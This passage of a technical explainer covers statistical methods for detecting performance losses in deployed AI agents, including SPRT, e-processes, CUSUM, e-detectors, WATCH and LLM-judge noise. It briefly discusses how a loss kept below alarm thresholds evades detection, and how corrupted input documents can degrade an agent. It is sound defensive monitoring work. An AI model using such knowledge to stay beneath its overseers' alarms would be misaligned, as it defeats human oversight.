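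A loss larger than the assumed one causes less trouble. If the agent loses two points, a test built for a one-point loss raises the alarm about 99% of the time, after about 1,700 tasks on average. A test built for a two-point loss would need only about 900, though with 80% power. It makes sense to build the test for the smallest loss worth investigating, even though it will take somewhat longer to detect larger losses than a test built for them.

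The SPRT also stops when its total reaches the lower limit, so the operator gets a result for the tasks so far but no protection against a later loss. At 1,000 tasks a day, restarting the test each time it ends without an alarm would mean about 140 tests a year. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the operator could expect about seven false alarms a year.

### Betting that something is wrong

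An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that something is wrong, and it rarely grows large if nothing is wrong. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and, before each task, bets that the agent will fail, at odds that are fair if the failure rate is 10%. Fair bets are unlikely to make the gambler rich, so if the gambler does get rich, the odds were probably wrong and the agent fails more than 10% of the time.

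Let xᵢ be 1 if task i fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let λᵢ be the size of the bet, a number between 0 and 10 that the gambler chooses before seeing the outcome. The wealth after n tasks is

Wₙ = [1 + λ₁(x₁ − 0.10)] × [1 + λ₂(x₂ − 0.10)] × … × [1 + λₙ(xₙ − 0.10)].

At a failure rate of 10%, each factor averages exactly 1, and at a lower rate it averages less. The operator raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%. *Ville's inequality* guarantees that

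P(Wₙ reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

when nothing is wrong. The reason is simple. Imagine many gamblers who each stop playing as soon as they have 20 units. Because the bets are fair, they can't end up with more than 1 unit each on average, so no more than one in twenty can ever have reached 20. The argument doesn't depend on how often anyone looks or how long the game lasts.

With λ = 1/9, a failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1 and a success multiplies it by 0.989. The SPRT's scores are the logarithms of these factors, so its total is the logarithm of the wealth. Ramdas and colleagues show that, for a single stated alternative, this bet makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest on average. An operator can therefore turn the SPRT into an e-process by removing the lower limit and raising the upper one to ln 20 = 3.00.

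With this change, detecting the one-point loss takes about 5,600 tasks on average instead of 3,500. The alarm sounds by task 5,730 in about two-thirds of cases and by about task 8,000 in 80%. But the SPRT's 20% chance of a miss disappears, because the wealth will eventually reach 20 if the loss is there from the start and persists. If the loss begins only after weeks of healthy operation, the wealth first has to recover from its decline during those weeks, which calls for a different kind of monitoring.

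An operator who doesn't know the size of the loss can split the starting unit equally among, for example, four gamblers who bet on failure rates of 10.5%, 11%, 12% and 15%, and track their combined wealth. If one of them has the right rate, the combined wealth is at least a quarter of what a single gambler betting on that rate would have. Detecting a one-point loss then takes at most about 8,100 tasks on average, compared with 5,600 for a lone gambler who bets on 11%. Detecting a five-point loss takes about 360 or fewer, compared with 620 for the same lone gambler. Splitting the stake matters most for small losses, because the wealth of a gambler who bets on 11% barely grows when the true rate is 10.5%.

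### What a confidence sequence adds

The wealth shows how strong the evidence for a loss is. The operator will also want to know how large the loss may be, and a *confidence sequence* answers that. It is a series of intervals, one after each task, that with a stated probability all contain the true failure rate at once:

P(Lₙ ≤ p ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary 95% interval is guaranteed a 95% chance of containing the rate only when it is calculated once, after a number of tasks chosen beforehand.

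The operator can build a confidence sequence from bets. For each possible failure rate, a gambler bets that the rate is wrong, and the interval contains every rate whose gambler has not yet reached 20 units. If the operator tunes the bets for around 5,730 tasks, the interval at that point extends about 1.2 percentage points either side of the observed rate, compared with about 0.8 for an ordinary interval.

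Suppose the agent has failed 1,650 of its first 15,000 tasks, which is 11%. The interval then runs from about 10.2% to 11.8%, so the loss relative to the 10% reference is between about 0.2 and 1.8 points. With 1,500 failures instead, the interval would run from about 9.2% to 10.8%, and the operator could rule out a loss of more than 0.8 points. The operator can't read such a limit directly from the wealth or an SPRT total.

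The formula makes a large difference. Lindon and colleagues use a very general one, in which the interval extends on each side by

0.85 × √{[ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)]/n}.

This method covers the entire distribution of a measurement, such as a waiting time in milliseconds, without assuming its shape. If an operator applied it to a plain success rate, the interval would be about ±3.7 points after 5,730 tasks and would need about 78,000 tasks to reach ±1 point. The version built from bets on the failure rate reaches ±1 point after about 8,300 tasks.

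### Comparing the methods

The figures in this table are for the one-point loss, a 5% false alarm rate and an exactly known reference. The interval in the last row is two-sided.

| Method | Tasks if the loss is present | Tasks if nothing is wrong | What the operator fixes beforehand | May it run indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed test | 5,730, with 80% power | 5,730 | Number of tasks | No |
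| Planned looks | More than the fixed test at most, fewer if an early look raises the alarm | The full planned number, unless there is a false alarm | Number of looks | No |
| SPRT | 3,500 on average, with 80% power | 2,600 on average | Size of the loss, both error rates | No, it ends at a limit |
| E-process | 5,600 on average, or 8,000 for 80% power | No end | Each bet, before the outcome | Yes |
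| Confidence sequence | 8,300 for an interval of ±1 point | No end | The number of tasks at which it should be narrowest | Yes |

The SPRT with a maximum length needs the fewest tasks when the question has a natural end, such as whether last night's model update did any harm. If the question stays open, it is worth running the extra tasks to use an e-process for the alarm and a confidence sequence for the size of the loss.

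All of these methods can be unreliable if tasks fail together. Ville's inequality holds only if, when nothing is wrong, every task has at most a 10% chance of failing given the earlier results. A slow database can break that condition for a whole afternoon. If shared causes double the variance of the daily failure count, the e-process's false alarm probability rises from 5% to about 20%. Raising the alarm limit from 20 to 400 brings the probability back to roughly 5%, but detection then takes about 11,100 tasks on average.

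A wrong reference rate is just as damaging. An operator who estimates normal performance from one week of tasks can easily be off by 0.3 percentage points. Suppose the operator's estimate is a 10% failure rate, but the healthy agent fails 10.3% of the time. A test that bets on 11% against 10% then has about a 30% chance of eventually raising an alarm. A test that adapts its bets to the data will almost certainly raise one. The alarm will correctly show that the rate isn't 10%, but it will be useless because the agent is still healthy. The longer a test may run, the closer the reference has to be to the true rate, or the more margin the operator has to leave above the reference.

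### Netflix's canary tests

Software companies avoid an outdated reference by measuring the old and new versions of a program at the same time. In a *canary test*, a small, randomly chosen group of users or devices gets the new version while a control group keeps the old one. A busy evening or a network fault affects both groups, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the new version.

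Lindon and colleagues describe two such tests at Netflix, each with a false alarm rate of 1%. In one, the new version made videos take longer to start after the viewer pressed play, and the sequential test detected this after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected it after about 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method, based on fixed tests, would have taken 30 minutes or longer. In the simulation where ordinary tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, the sequential test raised none, because its 5% limit on false alarms applies to a test that runs indefinitely and the simulation stopped after 5,000 pairs.

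Netflix compares whole distributions, not just averages, because a few very long delays can drive customers away while barely changing the average. Developers also set a tolerance so that a test can finish when nothing is wrong. The test ends once the confidence sequence shows that any difference is smaller than the tolerance.

*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes sequential canary tests as a successful tool at large technology companies. In a 2026 article for ERCIM News, Netflix's Michael Lindon writes that a single canary test may include hundreds of measurements, which again multiplies false alarms. He recommends a procedure for e-processes that limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, even when the measurements are related. An agent operator who tests 50 sources separately has the same problem.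 Under that procedure, if only one source stands out, its wealth must reach 1,000 instead of 20, which takes about 2.3 times as many tasks.

Netflix could detect faults quickly because its traffic was enormous and the faults were large enough to show in seconds. Corrupted inputs are also a different kind of fault. If an operator runs two versions of an agent side by side and both read the same corrupted document, both get worse and the comparison does not reveal the loss. A canary test can reveal a corrupted input only if the groups read different things, for example because the operator withholds one source from a random half of the tasks.

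### AgentAssay: sequential tests before release

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a tool that uses the SPRT to check whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools, model or control logic. The tool runs the agent repeatedly on test scenarios and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. The evaluation covered five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scenarios (e-commerce, customer support and code generation). The 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each.

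The SPRT cut the number of trials by 78% in all scenarios according to the abstract, but by about 50% according to the introduction. The lower figure is close to the theoretical reduction for the running example, which is 38% of tasks if the loss is present and 55% if it is absent. A 78% reduction is possible when the agent's true success rate is well outside the range between the two stated rates, because the total then reaches a limit quickly. An operator planning for a small loss should expect a reduction of about 50%.

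In Bhardwaj's planning example, detecting a ten-point drop with a fixed test takes about 100 trials per scenario. Detecting a one-point drop would take roughly 10,000. At three cents each, those trials would cost $300 per scenario, but at the $5 to $15 Bhardwaj gives for complex runs on leading models, they would cost $50,000 to $150,000. Even if the SPRT halves that cost, few teams would pay it before every release.

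The results come from one independent researcher's evaluation of his own tool, and they concern tests before release, where the developer chooses the scenarios, can repeat them at will and usually knows what changed. In live operation, customers choose the tasks, each task runs once, and corrupted web pages appear without warning. The reduction in trials therefore doesn't show how quickly the method would detect a small loss in production.

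### Choosing cases as results come in

So far, the tasks have come in the order customers sent them. When checking an outcome takes a lot of work, a reviewer would rather look where trouble seems likely and follow up on what they find. Choosing cases based on earlier results invalidates an ordinary test, but a betting test stays valid as long as the reviewer places each bet before seeing the next outcome.

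Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, built a test on this idea. The auditor sets a minimum success rate and bets that some group containing at least 5% of all cases falls below it. After each result, the auditor may switch to another group. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the auditor concludes that the system has a weak group. A second e-process tests the opposite claim, that the auditor's search will eventually find such a group. If its wealth reaches the limit, the system passes this audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance.

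One test of the method used a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human reviewers had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, and the system agreed with them in 88% of comparisons overall, but in only 58% for the worst category. With the minimum agreement set at 83%, an automatic auditor that learned as it went concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were. In a separate experiment on science questions with artificially added errors, an auditor that knew the weak group from the start needed only 15 to 25 cases. Learning auditors did best with tests that adjusted their bets to the failures found and allowed for a search period before the auditor found the weak group.

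The numbers can be this small because the test looks for a large drop in a small group. The exposed tasks in the earlier LangGraph example are also a small group with a large drop, so a reviewer whose records are split by source can treat each source as a group to bet on.

An adaptive audit can't estimate the agent's average loss, because a reviewer who hunts for failures will find a higher failure rate than customers experience. Whether the agent passes also depends on how well the reviewer searches. In the science-question experiment, auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed the weak group, and the system passed their audits.

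## Detecting a loss that begins at an unknown time

An agent may work normally for months before a false document enters its files. Catching the loss that follows requires *change detection*, monitoring for a change that begins at an unknown time. The tests described so far are slow to catch such a loss because they count every outcome since they started.

### Why a test started on the first day reacts slowly

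Suppose an operator runs the e-process that bets on 11% failures against 10%, and tracks the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. The logarithm falls by about 0.52 on a normal day, so after 100 normal days it is near −52. If the one-point loss begins on day 101, the logarithm rises by about 0.54 a day and takes about 103 days to climb from −52 to the alarm limit of 3. About 1,000 extra tasks fail in that time. If the loss had been there from the first day, the alarm would have come after about six days on average.

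A plain average has the same weakness. After 100 days at 10% failures and ten days at 11%, the failure rate since the start is 10.09%, which looks normal.

*Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, suggests instead tracking how far the running total has climbed from its lowest point, because the total falls before the change and rises after it. In the example, ten bad days lift the total from −52 to about −47. This is still far below the limit, but a climb of more than 5 is unusual for a healthy agent.

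### CUSUM, step by step

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, measures exactly this climb. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and it works as follows.

1. The operator states a normal failure rate and a raised one, and gives each outcome the same score as in the SPRT.
2. The total starts at zero. After each task, the operator adds the task's score, and if the result is below zero, resets the total to zero.
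3. When the total reaches the alarm limit h, the operator raises the alarm.

With sₙ for the score of task n, the total is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + sₙ).

The invented run below uses failure rates of 10% and 30%, which are far enough apart for a few tasks to trigger the alarm. A failure scores ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 and a success scores ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. The alarm limit is 3.

| Task | Outcome | CUSUM total | Total without resets |
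|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | success | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3 | failure | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | success | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 5 | success | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 6 | success | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| 7 | success | 0.09 | −0.41 |
| 8 | success | 0 | −0.66 |
| 9 | failure | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| 10 | failure | 2.20 | 1.54 |
| 11 | success | 1.95 | 1.29 |
| 12 | failure | 3.04, alarm | 2.38 |

The single failure at task 3 has no lasting effect, because the successes after it bring the total back to zero. Three failures in four tasks then trigger the alarm, while the total without resets is still short of the limit. A hundred more successes at the beginning would lower the last column by about 25 and leave the CUSUM column unchanged.

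Page arrived at the rule by repeating Wald's SPRT. Whenever one test ends with the conclusion that nothing is wrong, the operator starts another. Page suggested setting the lower limit at zero so that each restart happens as early as possible.

### Average run length and detection delay

A monitor that never stops will eventually raise a false alarm, so operators judge it by how often it does. The *average run length* is the mean number of tasks between false alarms. The *detection delay* is the number of tasks between the start of a loss and the alarm. Raising the alarm limit increases both the average run length and the detection delay.

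*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the conflict between quick detection and false alarms with a stream of random measurements whose average shifts after the first 500. The shift is a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to notice by eye. CUSUM with a limit of 2 raised the alarm 60 measurements after the shift. A limit of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at measurement 112.

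An operator might prefer a fixed 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, as in the previous tests. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) explains that under this stricter requirement, the delay in detecting a loss typically grows with the logarithm of the time the agent ran before the loss began, so no upper limit on the delay holds for every starting time. Accepting one false alarm per set number of tasks removes this problem.

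How short can the delay be? Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, gave the first general answer. He judged each monitor by its worst case, meaning the starting time and the earlier outcomes that delay the alarm most. For CUSUM, the worst case is a total that stands at zero when the loss begins. He found that as false alarms become rarer, the average worst-case delay of any monitor is at least about

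ln(average run length)/I₁,

where I₁ is the *information per task*, the average score of a task when the loss is present. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he proved that CUSUM comes close to this limit by treating a monitor as a collection of one-sided tests, with a new one starting at every task.

Lorden's limit applies when false alarms are extremely rare, and it can mislead in planning. For the one-point loss and one false alarm in 365,000 tasks, it gives a delay of 12.8/0.00054, or about 23,700 tasks, roughly three times CUSUM's actual delay. Each task carries so little information about a one-point loss that one false alarm in 365,000 tasks is not rare enough for the limit to be accurate.

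Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay at any false alarm rate, not just in the limit as false alarms become rare. The proof assumes that outcomes are independent and that the rates before and after the change are known exactly. Under those conditions, an operator who already runs CUSUM on successes and failures can shorten the worst-case delay only by accepting more false alarms or collecting more information from each task.

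### What the running example costs

At 1,000 tasks a day, one false alarm per 365,000 tasks is one a year. Moustakides (2004), in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, derived formulas that give the alarm limit and the delay:

average run length = (eʰ − h − 1)/I₀

detection delay = (h + e⁻ʰ − 1)/I₁

I₀ is the average amount by which a task lowers the total, before any reset, when nothing is wrong. For a loss from 90% to 89%, I₀ is 0.000525 and I₁ is 0.000540. In the first formula, eʰ − h − 1 must equal 365,000 × 0.000525, or about 192, so h = 5.29. The second formula gives 4.29/0.000540, or about 8,000 tasks.

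Each row of the table is for a CUSUM built for the loss in the first column.

| Loss size (points) | Alarm limit h | Average delay (tasks) | Delay at 1,000 tasks a day | Additional failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 600 | 14 hours | 30 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 2,700 | 2.7 days | 53 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 8,000 | 8 days | 80 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 22,000 | 22 days | 110 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 130,000 | over 4 months | 130 |

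These figures are approximate because the formulas assume that the total moves smoothly, while a real total jumps upwards with every failure and usually passes the limit by a little. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives a correction for this. With the limits in the table, the corrected average run length is perhaps 10% to 15% longer than planned for the five-point loss and about 3% longer for the one-point loss. The delays are worst-case averages, and the alarm comes sooner if the loss begins when the total is above zero. For a one-point loss that starts long after monitoring began, the average delay is closer to 7,000 tasks.

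As the loss gets smaller, the number of additional failures before the alarm rises, peaking at about 140 for a loss of about 0.15 points. For still smaller losses the number falls, but only because the yearly false alarm would have come soon anyway. Even so, a loss of 0.1 points causes over four times as many additional failures before the alarm as a loss of 5 points.

CUSUM is still much faster than looking at each day separately. If the operator raises an alarm on any day with 128 or more failures, false alarms come about once in 400 days, similar to the rate in the table. A one-point loss then goes undetected for about 25 days on average and causes about 245 extra failures. CUSUM needs eight days because it adds up several slightly bad days, none of which would reach 128 failures.

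These figures don't hold when tasks tend to fail together. If shared causes double the variance of the daily failure count, the CUSUM built for a one-point loss raises a false alarm about every 40 days instead of once a year. Raising its limit from 5.3 to 9.2 restores the yearly rate but increases the detection delay to about 13,400 tasks.

### Why an alarm for a tenth of a point is weak evidence

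A monitor can raise an alarm for a 0.1-point loss within the four months suggested by the table's last column, but that alarm is weak evidence of a loss. Within 132,000 tasks, an agent with the loss has about a 65% chance of triggering the alarm and a healthy agent has about a 25% chance, so the alarm is less than three times as likely with the loss as without it.

When the CUSUM total reaches the alarm limit h, the outcomes since the last reset are eʰ times as probable at the raised failure rate as at the normal one. This ratio is about 4,000 for the five-point loss, 200 for the one-point loss and 4.5 for the tenth-of-a-point loss, so an alarm is weaker evidence for smaller losses. The ratios somewhat overstate the evidence, because CUSUM picks the starting point that makes the recent outcomes look worst.

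An operator can check an alarm by running the fixed test on fresh tasks. For losses of one point or more, that takes less than a week, so a false alarm causes little uncertainty. For a loss of a tenth of a point, it takes a year and a half, and by then the agent will probably have a new model, so the alarm will no longer be relevant.

Building a monitor for a loss this small makes little sense at 1,000 tasks a day. A monitor built to detect a one-point loss also responds to smaller ones. With its limit of 5.3, it raises an alarm after about 26,000 tasks on average for a half-point loss, 60,000 for 0.3 points and 185,000 for 0.1 points, compared with 365,000 when nothing is wrong.

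Someone who knows the alarm rule can keep a loss small enough that alarms stay rare. The monitor still limits the damage, because it would end a five-point loss within days, whereas a year of that loss would cause about 18,000 additional failures. A loss of 0.3 points causes about three additional failures a day, or 1,100 a year, and the operator gets about six alarms a year instead of one. An operator who records every alarm, including those with no identified cause, will notice the increase. Comparing the whole year's results with the reference limits the damage further, because a year of tasks is enough to detect a loss of about 0.12 points, or about 440 additional failures.

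### Fixed and rolling references

These figures assume that the reference is correct. If it is wrong by 0.3 points, as a one-week estimate easily can be, the monitor may raise an alarm about every two months for a healthy agent, as it would for one with a 0.3-point loss. Reducing the reference's standard error to 0.1 points takes 90,000 tasks, or three months of normal work, and a 0.1-point error that makes the agent look worse still doubles the false alarms.

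An operator can use a *rolling reference*, which is recalculated from recent tasks. For example, the monitor could compare the last seven days with the 30 days before them. This keeps the reference up to date without any decision by the staff, and it works well for sudden, large losses. However, a sudden one-point loss begins to enter the reference after a week and fills it completely after 37 days. From then on, both periods have the same lowered rate, so comparing them can no longer reveal the loss.

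A comparison with a rolling reference may never detect a gradual loss, because the reference falls too. If the success rate falls by a hundredth of a point each day, it will be 3.65 points lower after a year. But the gap between the last seven days and the previous 30 is always about 0.19 points, less than half the comparison's standard error of 0.40 points. With a fixed 90% reference, CUSUM will usually raise an alarm within about three months, before the loss reaches one point.

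To detect small, lasting losses, the operator should therefore keep the reference fixed until there is a known reason to change it, such as a new model, a new tool, a different way of judging success or a new type of customer. A slow, unexplained decline is not a reason, since the monitor is meant to detect it. A new reference should come from tasks that somebody has checked for corrupted inputs, or from running the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks.

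Keeping the old references also helps, because five renewals that each lower the reference by 0.3 points add up to a 1.5-point loss, which no comparison between consecutive references would show.

Sometimes the operator knows the unacceptable rate better than the normal one. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) notes that most researchers fix the frequency of false alarms for one given normal distribution and then try to shorten the delay. He first considers instead fixing the delay for a given changed distribution and making false alarms as rare as possible. A company that has promised customers at least 88% success could use this approach, because the promise defines the changed rate even when the normal rate is uncertain.

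### E-detectors: monitoring without an exact outcome distribution

CUSUM's scores require a probability for every possible outcome. These probabilities are easy to specify when a task either succeeds or fails, but an operator who tracks money would have to estimate how likely every possible gain and loss is, and such estimates are usually wrong for rare large amounts. For these cases, Shin and colleagues developed *e-detectors*, which combine many e-processes that start at different times.

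The version they recommend when normal behaviour is not exactly known is easy to picture. Before each task, a new gambler arrives with one unit of money and bets, from then on, that something is wrong. If Lₙ is the factor by which task n multiplies each gambler's money, their combined wealth is

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

In the running example, the operator raises the alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches 365,000 units. When nothing is wrong, each gambler again ends up with at most one unit on average, so at least 365,000 gamblers must arrive, on average, for their wealth to reach that total. One gambler arrives per task, so the average run length is at least 365,000 tasks.

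This argument uses only the average of the bets, so the outcomes do not need to have a known distribution or all have the same one. For a success rate, the condition is the same as for a single e-process, so the guarantee still holds during a month of easier work, but not when a slow database makes many tasks fail together.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, using the difference between the team's score and its opponent's in each game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference would exceed 80 points and looked for a rise in the average from −1 or less to more than 1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the e-detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team. For a purchasing agent, the operator would look for a fall in the average gain per order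 instead of a rise. The operator needs reliable upper and lower limits on the gain per order but doesn't need a model of how it varies.

An e-detector can also follow CUSUM's pattern by using only the wealthiest gambler instead of the combined wealth. The same alarm limit of 365,000 gives the same guarantee but is far too cautious. In the running example, this limit corresponds to h = 12.8, and the method takes about 22,000 tasks to detect a one-point loss. Using the combined wealth takes about 8,700 tasks, a tenth more than the best possible CUSUM.

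When the exact probabilities are known, the combined-wealth rule is the older Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko report that this procedure has the shortest average delay of any method when the loss starts long after monitoring began and the operator restarts the monitor after every false alarm. These conditions describe most live agents better than Lorden's worst case does. But the procedure's advantage over CUSUM is small in practice. Both take about 7,000 tasks to detect the loss under these conditions, and in Pepelyshev and Polunchenko's study of share prices, Shiryaev–Roberts seemed only slightly better.

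### When neither the normal nor the lowered rate is known

An e-detector of this kind still needs a stated boundary between normal and abnormal results. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes that requirement with a method that tests whether any single, constant outcome distribution could explain the whole record.

The method keeps a separate group of gamblers betting against each candidate, such as a constant failure rate of 9%, 10% or 11%. The operator raises the alarm only when even the least successful group has reached the limit, which means no constant rate fits the record. With a limit of 365,000, the average run length is again at least 365,000 tasks. The probability of a false alarm in the first m tasks is at most m/365,000, so it is at most about 8% for the first month at 1,000 tasks a day. The method detects changes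 in either direction.

If a long normal period precedes the loss, the detection delay is roughly the logarithm of the alarm limit divided by the information per task, as in Lorden's theory. The method can't detect a loss that is present from the first task, because an agent that has always failed 11% of the time shows no change in its failure rate. Saha and Ramdas point out that no method could distinguish such an early change from normal operation without a boundary set beforehand.

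Such a monitor avoids the main fault of a rolling reference because it never discards old outcomes. A gradual decline therefore eventually becomes inconsistent with any constant rate. However, the monitor can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A weekly cycle or a gradual shift towards harder requests also breaks the assumption of a constant rate, so the operator would get an alarm even though the agent works as well as ever.

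### WATCH: separating a harmless change of mix from a harmful one

A change in the mix of tasks can look like a loss. Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks are easy and it succeeds at 92% of them, while the other 20% are hard and it succeeds at 82% of them. If hard tasks grow to 30% of the total, its overall success rate falls from 90% to 89%, even though it does each kind of task as well as before.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to distinguish harmless changes from changes that make a model's predictions wrong. It is meant for models that predict an outcome from given data, such as a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from medical records. If a hospital begins to treat more young adults, whose risk is usually low and easy to predict, the change is harmless. But if a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the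 model's predictions become wrong because the same data now lead to different outcomes.

WATCH compares each prediction error with a stored set of errors from normal operation and calculates what share of the stored errors are larger. When nothing has changed, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. WATCH keeps a running score that tends to grow when the spread is uneven, and a high score is evidence of a change. A second score is calculated from the incoming data alone, without the answers. When this second score passes a limit, WATCH begins to reweight the stored errors so that cases similar to the current ones count more.

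The main alarm sounds only if the errors remain unusual after this adjustment. WATCH then classifies the problem as unfamiliar data if the second gambler has also found a change, and otherwise as a change in the relation between the data and the right answer.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on data from a survey of medical spending. In each of 200 runs, they changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 test cases, in a way that did not make the model's predictions less reliable. On average, a standard monitor of the same kind raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH adapted without raising one. In another experiment, they brightened test photographs. Only the standard monitor raised an alarm when the brightening was mildest and more than half of the photographs were unchanged. Both monitors raised an alarm when the brightening was strongest and 30% of the photographs were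 unchanged.

They also measured how many cases WATCH needed to detect a real change in the relation between data and answers, and compared it with earlier tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track the error rate directly. The table gives average delays, first with a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm and then with an average run length of 20,000 cases.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Error tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Error tracking, run length 20,000 |
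|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast under the stricter rule. Under a rule based on average run length, which suits continuous monitoring better, most of this advantage disappears, and on the bicycle data the two methods are equal within the margin of error. WATCH still took less computing time on that data, because the error-tracking method's work grows with the square of the number of cases. The detection delays of 100 to 200 cases show that these changes were large, so the experiments provide little evidence about detecting a loss of one percentage point.

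Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theorem about the false alarm guarantee. The original version left out a condition on how the data may depend on earlier data, and they published a counterexample. They state that the condition holds in the setting of their experiments, so the measured results remain valid.

An agent operator who uses this method has to decide which parts of a task count as incoming data. If they include the pages and documents the agent read, a growing number of corrupted documents looks like a change in the mix of tasks, and the monitor may adapt to it. The incoming data should therefore include only the customer's request, so that a corrupted document appears as worse results on the same kind of request. WATCH also needs the right answer to every new case, which the operator may get weeks later or never.

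## When true outcomes come late, or another model judges them

The calculations so far assume that the operator learns each outcome as soon as the task ends, but for many agents it takes much longer. A customer may ask for a refund weeks after an order, a borrower may default months after an agent approved the loan, and a fault in code may stay hidden until somebody uses the affected feature. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical delays of days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions.

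Other outcomes are known only if somebody checks the work. If staff check 50 of the running example's 1,000 daily tasks, it takes 115 days instead of six to collect the 5,730 results needed to detect a one-point loss.

### A 30-day wait adds 30 days to every alarm

If every outcome arrives 30 days after its task, the operator needs the same number of tasks as before, but every alarm comes 30 days later. The table shows the effect on the CUSUM monitors described earlier, with 1,000 tasks a day and one false alarm a year.

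| Loss size (points) | Delay, immediate outcomes | Delay, outcomes after 30 days | Additional failures, immediate outcomes | Additional failures, outcomes after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 hours | 31 days | 30 | 1,530 |
| 2 | 2.7 days | 33 days | 53 | 650 |
| 1 | 8 days | 38 days | 80 | 380 |
| 0.5 | 22 days | 52 days | 110 | 260 |

The wait does the most harm when the loss is large, because a good monitor would otherwise have caught it within hours. After removing a false document, the operator also has to wait another month for the first outcomes that could show whether the repair worked.

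Outcomes often arrive gradually, which makes recent tasks look better than they are. Yesterday's orders have had little time to be refunded, so counting every order without a refund as a success overestimates the current success rate. To avoid this, an operator can compare tasks at the same age, such as by checking the share of orders refunded within seven days against the same share in the reference period.

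This comparison can also be faster than waiting for complete outcomes. Suppose half of all failures are discovered within seven days. The seven-day failure rate is then 5% normally and 5.5% with the one-point loss. Detecting that difference in a single fixed test takes about 12,100 tasks, or 12 days of work plus the seven-day wait, for a total of 19 days. A test using complete outcomes takes only six days of work but a 30-day wait, for a total of 36 days.

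Solozobov points out that such methods assume a stable reporting pattern, and that early outcomes may not represent the rest. If a company makes its refund form easier to find, more customers will apply in the first week and the monitor may raise an alarm. The seven-day rate will barely move if corrupted inputs cause failures that take longer than usual to notice.

### Complaints, retries and corrections

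Complaints cost nothing to collect, but they leave out every failure that customers don't notice or don't complain about. This matters especially for corrupted inputs, which can lead the agent to produce a report with a wrong but plausible figure. Such a report draws fewer complaints than one that never arrives. Some customers also complain about work that was correct.

A *retry*, when a user makes the same request again, comes sooner than a complaint. But users also repeat requests because they have changed their minds, and those who give up or believe a false answer don't retry at all. If the false document is still among the agent's inputs, a retry could return the same answer and convince the user that it is right.

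Corrections show more precisely what went wrong, because the operator can compare the agent's draft with the version the user kept. But many edits only change the style, and a user who trusts the agent's figures won't correct them. The number of corrections can also fall because reviewers have become less careful.

Solozobov groups complaint rates with other signs from daily operations, such as how often staff review or override a system's decisions. These signs can lag the underlying problem by days or weeks, and they change with new policies, seasons and staffing. An operator should therefore check true outcomes when complaints rise, but should not take a steady complaint rate as proof that nothing is wrong.

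### How a judge's errors shrink the visible loss

A language model can judge every task within minutes, reading the request and the agent's answer and marking the task as a success or a failure. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real successes it marks as successes, and its *specificity* is the share of real failures it marks as failures.

If the true success rate is p, the judge correctly accepts p × sensitivity of all tasks and wrongly accepts (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, the sum can be rearranged:

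judged success rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity).

As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the last term is constant. A fall in p therefore lowers the judged success rate by only

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

times as much. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

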